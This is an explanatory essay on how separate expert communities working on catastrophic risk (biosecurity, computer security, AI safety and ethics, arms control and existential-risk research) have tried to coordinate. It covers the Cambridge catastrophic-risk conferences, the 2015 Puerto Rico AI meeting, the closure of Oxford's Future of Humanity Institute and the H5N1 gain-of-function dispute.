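# How separate expert communities learn to coordinate on catastrophic risk

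## Which communities work on catastrophic risk, and why do they work apart?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change, and the misuse or failure of powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is more extreme and threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Biologists, computer-security researchers, AI researchers, arms-control specialists and technology companies all work on some of these risks. Each group forms a risk community, meaning people who work on one kind of danger and share training, meetings, journals and standards of evidence. The communities grew up separately, and since about 2011 workshop and conference organisers have tried to connect them.

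The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe is a convention, and it has changed over time. Sundaram and Mani (2025) trace the changes in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit, raised the threshold to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, to distinguish events with no historical precedent.

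These numbers are arbitrary, but they affect which experts consider a danger part of their field. Covid-19 has killed far less than a tenth of humanity, with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all. The influenza of 1918 also fell short, killing 5.4% of the people then alive on the highest estimate. An epidemiologist can therefore spend a career on the worst pandemics of modern times without studying one that meets the 10% threshold.

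### Who they are

Most life scientists who study pathogens work in universities or public institutes. They treat an experiment as evidence if another laboratory can repeat it, and they normally report it in a journal article with full methods. They answer to their funders, the head of their laboratory and national biosafety law. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, found little ethical or social engagement in pathogen research beyond those legal duties. Concerns about safety and security have usually come from epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists outside the field. Hierarchy probably contributes to this, because a doctoral student in the natural sciences depends on a senior researcher for money, materials and the research question, and so has little room to object to the question.

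Biosecurity specialists try to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms. They work mostly for governments, health agencies and think tanks. They cannot confirm their warnings by experiment, so they reason from past outbreaks, laboratory accidents, old weapons programmes and their own judgement of what an adversary could do. They also withhold some details from publication, because a precise account of a weakness can serve as instructions for exploiting it. A risk that comes from spreading true information is called an information hazard.

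Computer-security researchers have nearly the opposite instinct. A working break-in proves that a system is insecure, and the discoverer publishes the method after giving the maker time to repair the flaw, often 90 days. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, compared the two fields after about a year in biosecurity and a longer career in software. Good security researchers write detailed posts that teach others to find similar flaws, and they routinely attack new systems in order to improve them. Both habits would be bad practice in biosecurity. Security researchers work for software firms, consultancies, universities or themselves, and they answer largely to clients and to the opinion of their peers.

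The difference exists because a software company can send out a repair overnight, and nobody can do that for the human immune system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) relays the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may be closer to biology here, because flaws in AI models are also hard to fix. If that is right, governments would bear more of the responsibility for AI than they do now.

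Two communities study harm from AI. AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and have historically focused on severe future harm. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and social harm, and have historically focused on systems already in use. Both took shape as organised fields in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI ethics researchers gathered around two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), and they give special weight to the experience of people affected by AI systems. Many hold university posts and publish through peer review. Audits of systems already in use are a typical form of evidence in their work.

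AI safety researchers more often work inside AI companies or at non-profits that depend on a small circle of donors, as the news outlet Transformer describes in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. The researchers combine experiments on current models with forecasts and arguments about models that do not exist yet. Many post preprints, or essays on the web forum LessWrong, instead of publishing in journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

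Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community passes on its ideas through career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that relying heavily on trust and reputation can leave everyone thinking alike. The field's boundaries are also disputed. The simplest definition counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, which would include most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. In practice, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom publish together.

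Company technologists build and sell AI systems, and some are also AI safety researchers. They have evidence that outsiders lack, such as internal tests of unreleased models, but less freedom to publish it. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened their control over staff publications from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, mostly to check how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from people who have left one company, but the incentive behind them is plausible because staff answer to managers, who answer to investors and customers.

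Arms-control and governance specialists advise governments, and many work for one. They rely on treaty texts, inspections, intelligence and the record of how states have behaved, and much of this is secret. The politicians they serve worry about having failed to act when they should, while scientists worry about reporting a finding that is not robust. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, attributes this observation to Claire Craig, who has written on how the British government communicates risk. The specialists and scientists have little contact even where a treaty covers the science directly. Sundaram notes that many people see the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as unconnected to a biologist's everyday work.

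Scholars of existential risk study all these dangers as a class. The earliest were worried physicists. Philosophers, especially Bostrom, made existential risk an academic subject in the early 2000s. Newer work draws on many disciplines and treats catastrophe as a failure of connected systems. A few university centres and non-profits employ these scholars, who answer to their host institutions and donors. They use argument, scenarios and structured surveys of experts because there are almost no catastrophes on record to examine. The field is small. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". These counts miss much of the work, which appears in reports, on forums and in shared Google documents.

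### What falls between them

Governments and treaty bodies mostly handle these dangers one hazard at a time, so each community also has its own officials and laws. That works tolerably well when a danger falls within one field. But when recognizing a danger takes knowledge from two fields, both may miss it because neither sees anything alarming in the part it knows.

People who studied volcanoes as a global catastrophic risk, for example, long concentrated on rare, giant super-eruptions. In 2021 Lara Mani and colleagues instead looked for places where volcanoes are close to clusters of shipping lanes, submarine cables and other systems that the whole world depends on. At these "pinch points", a much smaller eruption could do worldwide damage by cutting trade and communications. A volcanologist would see no global threat in the eruption itself, and people who plan shipping routes do not usually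 study volcanoes.

Experts who train separately also have disputes that are partly about definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century at about 1 in 10,000. Mike Cassidy and Mani argued that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption may be as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani report that Cassidy and Mani also warned that wild underestimates can give large eruptions lower priority in funding for risk reduction and mitigation. But an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending humanity's prospects, so the two estimates are for different events, and part of the gap between them comes from this difference in definition.

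Other gaps lie between biology and computing. Biologists rely on DNA databanks, so a weakness in a databank's security is a biological problem, but few biologists are trained to spot one. Schneier on Security's *When Biology Becomes Software* (2019) calls this area "cyberbiosecurity" and notes that the term is contested. Gaps can open within biology too. Early planning for mirror bacteria, synthetic cells whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, went ahead largely without immunologists.

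In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed a way to identify dangers that need several kinds of expert. For each danger, they ask which critical system it would damage, how the damage would spread across the world, and why prevention would fail. For an asteroid, the answers are the food supply, a dust cloud that blocks sunlight, and the lack of any technology to stop the impact. Answering these questions takes an agronomist, an atmospheric scientist and a space engineer, who have little reason to meet in their ordinary work.

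### Three meanings of "coordination"

The usual name for the remedy is coordination, a word that covers at least three different activities.

Communities can share lessons, with one learning from another's experience and otherwise carrying on as before. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought AI researchers to Asilomar in a deliberate echo of that meeting. But the awkward parts of a lesson can get lost when another community borrows it. Some 150 molecular biologists attended in 1975, with a handful of lawyers and a single bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, as Sundaram points out.

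Communities can also divide work so that each does the part it is best at. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison describes how the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this from late 1940. Its managers split the staff into five groups, one for each working part of a radar set, from the device that supplied pulses of power to the screen that displayed the image. They assigned people without regard to profession, so an electrical engineer might have the desk next to a cosmic-ray physicist.

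Agreeing on priorities is harder than agreeing on principles, because somebody's concern has to wait. The AI researchers at Asilomar in 2017 produced 23 principles covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. People worried about present systems and people worried about future ones could both sign the list. But the list is unranked, so it doesn't settle which concern should get the next grant or researcher.

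### Cooperation without agreement

Sociologists, historians and political scientists have studied how different groups of experts work together. Three of their ideas are relevant to catastrophic risk, and they differ on how much agreement the groups need.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, described epistemic communities as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for valid knowledge, and a policy aim. The scientists who pressed for protection of the ozone layer are a standard case. A profession such as economics is too broad to qualify because its members share methods but not values, while a lobby shares values but lacks a common understanding of causes. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence turned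 against their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would not. By this test, the scientists who studied whales qualified as an epistemic community in the politics of whaling, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not.

Haas predicts that experts will bring governments together, though within limits set by power, when the experts already agree on causes and values and officials are uncertain enough to ask for help, often after a shock. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, relaxed the first condition somewhat, since the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases, so it is a weak guide to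 how several such communities interact. Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety researchers as an epistemic community. A single community that also included biologists, security researchers and diplomats seems a long way off because these groups judge evidence so differently.

Star and Griesemer (1989) offer a more hopeful answer in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in its early decades. The museum depended on amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and professional biologists, who wanted quite different things from it. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation." These groups cooperated through boundary objects, which were flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise.

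The map of California was one boundary object. Collectors filled its outline with trails and campsites, and biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones. Another was the standard form that collectors completed for each animal. It specified how to record a specimen but not why anyone wanted the record, so the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, could build ecological theories on the work of people who had no interest in those theories. Star and Griesemer also counted ordered collections, such as the museum, and rough general concepts, such as a species.

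Their account predicts that groups will cooperate wherever they share something to work on that also serves each group's own purposes, and it suggests that a shared method will spread further than a shared theory. The 10% threshold for a global catastrophe may already help groups cooperate in this way. Sundaram and Mani call it arbitrary but report that researchers use it as shorthand for the scale they have in mind.

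Galison borrowed the idea of the trading zone from anthropology and sets out his full argument in *Image and Logic* (1997). Two peoples can exchange goods while they disagree about what the goods mean, and they often develop a simplified contact language to do it. Physicists and engineers at the radar laboratory did something similar while keeping their separate professions. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to replace a complicated device with a simple imaginary circuit that behaved the same way from the outside, and he later used the same method in fundamental physics.

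Contact between communities can be very narrow at first. Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* describes string theorists and geometers who, in about 1990, could hardly follow each other's methods but had both calculated the number of curves of a certain type. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, and when they corrected it they got the physicists' figure. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

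On this view, groups can cooperate when each needs something from the other and a limited common language is enough to get it. Outside pressure helps, as the war did with radar. The groups don't need equal standing; the engineers had much less prestige than the physicists but still changed how the physicists calculated. Communities working on catastrophic risk are under plenty of pressure, but they have few numbers that two communities can work out separately and then check against each other. That may be the biggest difference from Galison's cases.

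Experience at the radar laboratory also gives some reason to doubt that occasional contact is enough. One of its physicists complained that seminars "seldom go into sufficient detail to mean much" and that written reports were either too detailed or unread. The physicist's remedy was to have people work side by side in the same group.

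## How have meetings since 2011 connected them?

People who bring experts together on catastrophic risk have two famous older models. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They met privately and as individuals rather than as government delegates. The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA was more open, with 16 journalists present, as Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025). It led to official guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health a year later, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) locates its legacy more in the idea that scientists can govern themselves than in any specific rule. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar has become "mythical" and that people invoke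 it in all sorts of ways. At the meeting itself, lawyers warned the biologists that others would step in if they did not take the lead, and South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) argues that money and politics played an even bigger role than the scientists did.

### A research centre as convener

Oxford's meetings preceded the newer ones. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005, held a conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008 and its first conference on AI in January 2011. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the AI conference. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls the 2008 conference an important milestone in building an academic community. Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and warns that the history is neither unbiased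 nor complete.

Later in 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price then spoke to Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had already written a book on threats to humanity's future. They arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge, where the three agreed to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its website went up in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon expanded beyond AI to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, which made it a natural host for people from different fields.

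In an account of its tenth-anniversary panel, CSER (2021) reports that Tallinn named three problems that existential risk research faced in 2011: funding, talent and reputation. Academics would not commit their careers to the subject without money, good colleagues and some assurance that other academics would take it seriously.

The founders worked on reputation first. Price told Hebden that they had deliberately filled the advisory board with "extremely well-respected" people to counter any "perception of flakiness". The physicist Stephen Hawking joined, along with leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. By 2015 Price thought the plan was working and gave CSER part of the credit for a big change in attitudes to AI risk. CSER may deserve some credit, but Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and several well-known technologists began to voice the same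 worry at about that time, so it is unclear how much the board contributed.

Famous names could also put people off. Lalitha Sundaram, then a synthetic biologist in a Cambridge laboratory, came to the field through a lunchtime discussion series on responsible research, and first heard the term "existential risk" there. In Sundaram's first week at CSER, the magazine *Wired* ran an article about "supermen saving the world". Sundaram feared that outsiders would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project, but stayed and later wrote the critique of pathogen research used in the previous section.

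CSER's funding came slowly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, became CSER's executive director and told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university will pay for a centre with famous people in it. The first three postdoctoral researchers were not due to start until the summer of 2015. Before then, CSER was mostly a network and could do little besides bring people together.

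Some of CSER's first meetings were with German partners. The German government's scientific attaché approached CSER in October 2013, and in September 2014 the two sides held a joint meeting on existential risk. Two workshops followed, one on managing risk in biotechnology and another, hosted by Volkswagen that December, on research into flu transmission. Hebden's account is based on interviews with CSER's founders and director. It doesn't identify any participants or decisions, so the workshops are the only visible result of the joint meeting. CSER partly intended its meetings to lead to more meetings. Hebden describes a method in which relationships formed at one event lead to workshops, which then produce further relationships. In early 2015 CSER added a monthly seminar, starting with a debate on bird flu experiments.

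### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute, then a year old, held a much larger meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn and CSER helped fund and organise it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to identify research that would help people gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls.

The organisers wanted the people who were building AI to attend, and they came. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific organising committee, with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The caption to the group photograph lists nearly 80 names. Many were AI researchers, but the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include economists, a law professor, philosophers, a hedge-fund partner and members of Google's policy staff. The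 entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Other sessions dealt with jobs, with law and ethics, and with how and when AI might reach human level. None dealt with pandemics, climate change or nuclear weapons. The Puerto Rico meeting connected groups with a stake in one danger, above all AI developers and people who feared AI.

Most sessions lasted three hours, with a few short talks and then a long discussion. The organisers set aside more than two hours after lunch for small groups to meet on the beach. They excluded journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. In its privacy, the conference was closer to Pugwash than to Asilomar. Privacy makes it easier for a company researcher to admit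 doubts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone changed their mind.

The meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Will artificial intelligence bring us utopia or dystopia* (2015) says the conference also helped to launch a research programme backed by Musk. Sandberg reports that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the programme's first round of grants.

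Evidence of the meeting's influence also comes from outside the organising group. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was helping a large foundation choose causes, had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had given so little attention to arguments about AI risk. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, staff paused the inquiry when they heard of a coming conference on this topic, attended it, and then studied the open letter and the research priorities. This was almost certainly the Puerto Rico meeting, since Howie Lempel of GiveWell is in the photograph. The project Lempel worked on became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which is AI safety's largest donor.

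Most of the field remained unconvinced after the Puerto Rico meeting. Ten months later, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers still found Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral problems. The meeting's attendees were a selected group, and some were already persuaded. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines as a doctoral student. The meeting probably did more to introduce interested people to each other and to a source of funding than to persuade sceptics.

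### The first Cambridge conference, 2016

Meetings on AI continued to multiply. Early in 2017 AI researchers discussed malicious uses of AI with security specialists in Oxford, and all three of CSER's founders took part in the Asilomar conference, the sequel to the one in Puerto Rico, according to CSER (2017). Shortly before, CSER had held a broader meeting, the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which covered three kinds of danger and took place at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016.

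The organisers stated their aim in a notice on the website of Cambridge Global Food Security, another research centre at the university. They wanted to bring together "distinct" but complementary communities and ask how they could best cooperate and where to direct their efforts, over the rest of the decade and beyond. They mentioned scientists and technologists from different fields, security and risk researchers, and governance specialists.

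An earlier call for papers, on the website of the university's humanities research centre, CRASSH, instead borrows Tallinn's phrase "xrisk ecosystem" and describes a single thriving community with a common interest in the hazards of powerful technologies. A single community mainly needs a place to gather, but separate communities also need a reason to listen to each other. Probably few climate scientists or biologists in 2016 would have considered themselves part of such an ecosystem.

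Each day had its own subject. The first was on machine intelligence, with the subtitle "Creating a Community for Beneficial AI". The second was on damage to Earth systems, which covered biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks. The third was on bioengineering, and here the organisers wanted lessons from recent cases about how communities come to engage with each other. An opening session took up the wider problem of combining what the communities had to offer. On every day the organisers put the same three questions:

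- What is the best current understanding of the risks, and of ways to reduce them?
- What can people learn from the history of engagement with these risks in universities, industry and government?
- Where should the communities working on these risks go next?

Asking every field the same questions makes the answers comparable. Newcomers could learn the most from the question about history, because biologists had been arguing about the control of their research since the 1970s, while AI safety had barely begun as an organised field. The plan's weakness is that a busy specialist can attend one day and miss the other two.

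CSER's *CCCR 2016* lists 13 keynote speakers from a mix of fields, including Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, and Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson. Zabta Shinwari of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences spoke about successes and failures in teaching young researchers to work responsibly. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute reviewed the history and future of AI safety research, and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, talked about AI's limits. Younger researchers could submit papers for mixed sessions on the second day. No keynote speaker represented an AI company, although DeepMind's founders had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting less than two years before.

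The conference's most substantial result was a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*, with 14 papers and an introduction by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Many of the papers began as conference talks. The issue included Avin and colleagues' method for working out which experts a given danger requires.

Some of the papers carried knowledge from one community to another. Michael Crowley, Lijun Shang and Malcolm Dando warned that advances in neuroscience could put new strain on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Jo Husbands of the US National Academies wrote about dual-use research, which is meant to do good but could also do harm. Husbands proposed treating this danger as part of scientists' general social responsibility, because that makes scientists part of the solution as well as a source of the problem.

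Other papers challenged the existential-risk scholars themselves. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that the field had concentrated on sudden catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, and neglected slower, more complex ways a civilisation could fail. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza made a similar criticism from ecology, where researchers understand little about how stresses on an ecosystem reinforce each other. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh largely accepted the point and called for a wider scope. The conference seems to have achieved some of what its organisers hoped, since outside specialists helped change the hosts' view of their subject.

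There was less agreement on AI. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, who worked on ethics and foresight for the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, called speculation about general AI premature. They thought it drew attention away from more pressing problems with the specialised AI of the time. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to others. Such trade-offs are harder to avoid when funders divide a limited budget.

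One proposal in the issue reached beyond academia. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan recommended that the British parliament have an all-party group on future generations, and they launched one in January 2018. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not claim that the conference prompted the group, and it might well have been formed anyway.

Nearly everything known about the conference comes from the people who ran it. The papers are public and leave no doubt that participants exchanged ideas. It is much harder to tell from the special issue whether the AI researchers, ecologists and biologists kept working together afterwards, because they mostly wrote separate papers for it.

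### Shared problems and outside partners

For the second conference, at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018, CSER abandoned the division by hazard. CSER's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019) sets out four challenges that researchers face whichever danger they study:

- evaluation and impact
- evidence
- scope and focus
- communication

This was arguably a better way to bring people from different fields together. An AI researcher and a volcanologist know little about each other's hazards, but both have to reason about events that have never happened. It also fits Star and Griesemer's finding that groups can cooperate using a shared method without sharing a theory.

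Two of the talks, for example, covered problems that apply to more than one hazard. CSER's *Making the Most of Limited Evidence In Global Catastrophic Risk Analysis (CCCR2018)* used nuclear war and advanced AI as examples to argue that people can often make a good decision without a detailed calculation of the risk. In CSER's *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly (CCCR2018)*, Alexandra Freeman drew on research into how the public understands numbers and suggested a "risk ladder" that would place very rare events alongside familiar ones.

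According to CSER's *CCCR 2018*, the conference built on recommendations from 2016. Beard and Rhodes, who wrote its official report, say it was meant to reflect on the work so far, learn from other disciplines, and keep up links with other communities. Both were on CSER's staff, so this is again the organisers' view. The 2020 conference looked back at Rees's book *Our Final Century*, 17 years after it was published. According to CSER's list of past conferences, the speakers included Lindley Johnson of NASA and Nancy Connell of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

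The conference returned to Jesus College from 19 to 21 April 2022. The programme (CSER, 2022) gives one day each to future risks, real catastrophes and global solutions. On the second day Robin Gorna, who had worked on AIDS since 1986, talked about lessons from that epidemic and Covid-19 for communicating risk, and a panel discussed lessons from Fukushima and Covid-19. A colonel from the Ministry of Defence's long-range planning centre spoke on another day, as did Oliver Letwin, a former government minister. The session on AI covered both AI ethics and AI safety, which don't often share a session. Tina Park, who works with people affected by AI systems, gave a keynote, and the panel that followed included David Krueger, who studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions.

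Each afternoon had a two-hour workshop. In one, participants were to use the results of CSER's earlier horizon scans, in which experts propose and score emerging issues, to map future biological catastrophes. In another, they were to start building a group to link scientists with policymakers. Such workshops partly provide the side-by-side work that the physicist at the wartime radar laboratory had wanted, although two hours is a short time for it.

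The main programme still drew fairly heavily on CSER's own people. Of the 23 speakers with a biography in the booklet, 12 were CSER staff, affiliates or founders. But all six keynote speakers came from elsewhere, as did most of the people who gave the 24 seven-minute "lightning talks".

### Oxford closes, Cambridge continues

FHI shut down on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. It had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Sandberg blames the university's philosophy faculty, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 went unspent. Sandberg recalls that staff jokingly measured bureaucracy in "Oxfords", with one Oxford equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small, already approved grant into the institute's account. Ough reports in *Looking Back at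 the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute's closing statement cited "increasing administrative headwinds". These are the institute's explanations, and the faculty may well disagree.

The closure removed a place where philosophers, computer scientists and biosecurity researchers had worked down the corridor from each other, and conferences cannot replace that. Some connections survived because people kept them when they moved to other institutions. The institute's largest team had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies, and five months after the closure he was in Cambridge for a panel on the field's recent history.

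That panel was part of the 2024 conference, on 17 and 18 September. The organisers announced in CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024) that they wanted to "break silos between different communities", much the same goal they had set eight years earlier. By 2024 they defined those communities more broadly, and invited historians, people who study antimicrobial resistance or pollution, and specialists in ordinary disaster planning. One session was about what researchers on global catastrophic risk and researchers on systemic risk, the danger that one failure sets off others, could learn from each other.

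They also shared control of the sessions. In CSER's programme, each of the five main sessions had two chairs, one from the centre and one from outside, such as Pamla Gopaul of the African Union Development Agency. Only two of the 25 talks in these sessions had a CSER speaker. The leading AI companies were not on the programme.

Jenty Kirsch-Wood of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, one of the outside chairs, ran a session with CSER's Lara Mani. Kirsch-Wood had given a keynote in 2022. In 2025 Sundaram and Mani wrote their review of the field for the same UN office. This is probably the best sign that the conference series helped sustain a working relationship between communities, though the two organisations could have found each other by other routes.

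CSER planned a sixth conference, on governance, for 17 and 18 September 2026 at Magdalene College. Tickets cost £120, or £60 for students, according to the University of Cambridge's booking page, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026). *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from C2D3, the university's data-science centre, invited posters on climate, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and offered a few bursaries to people who could not afford to come. Both sources are advance notices, so they don't show whether the conference took place or who attended.

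By 2026, Cambridge was one of several organizers of such meetings. Stanford held a symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk that April, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* describes an October summit on climate catastrophe in Reykjavík, meant to bring together scientists, funders, entrepreneurs, policymakers and Indigenous leaders, who "rarely share the same room".

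The heads of the AI companies were meeting elsewhere. On 17 September, the day the Cambridge conference was due to open, Gioino (2026) reported in *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* that the king had summoned leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to Scotland to discuss how to keep AI under human control. They included Hassabis, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting 11 years earlier. The companies made no commitments, according to Stan (2026) in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

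## Why did meetings not settle the dispute over bird flu experiments?

The dispute over bird flu experiments was more than three years old when CSER chose it for its first monthly seminar in 2015. The two sides knew each other's arguments well. They debated in person and answered each other's papers in the same journal. Yet their estimates of the chance of a disaster differed by a factor of about 40 million.

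The H5N1 bird flu virus seldom infected people and did not pass between them, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could become a pandemic virus naturally. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that someone would use the papers to recreate it.

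Such work is a small part of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most gain-of-function research is unrelated to pandemics, and the breadth of the term later caused problems.

### A board that could only advise

The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board itself included members of several expert communities. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Late in 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. Scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage.

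In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of an updated version of one paper and 12 to 6 for a revised version of the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The board had no legal power to enforce either recommendation.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, the virologists Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced a voluntary pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the work as safe and important but accepted that the public debate needed time. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In December 2012 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, held a workshop to hear flu researchers' views on draft funding rules. The virologists ended the pause the next month, before the rules came out, and cited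 the workshop as one reason.

Those rules, issued in February 2013, set seven conditions for funding. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, is that the virus must be one that could evolve naturally. If it could not, the research would be the only likely source of an outbreak.

### Rival statements

The argument might have faded without a series of safety lapses at US government laboratories in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax that they should have inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These incidents showed that some of the country's best laboratories made basic mistakes, although none involved engineered pandemic viruses.

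That July a group of scientists calling itself the Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. It said accidents with such pathogens "raise grave new concerns", as quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*. A second group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". It added that risks and benefits are hard to weigh accurately because nobody can foresee all the results of such research. The groups therefore disagreed about whether a calculation of risks and benefits could settle the dispute, as well as about whether the work should stop in the meantime.

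In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause, which may have covered about 18 NIH projects, was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held international symposia in December 2014 and March 2016. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered a risk-benefit analysis, and the biosecurity board made recommendations in May 2016.

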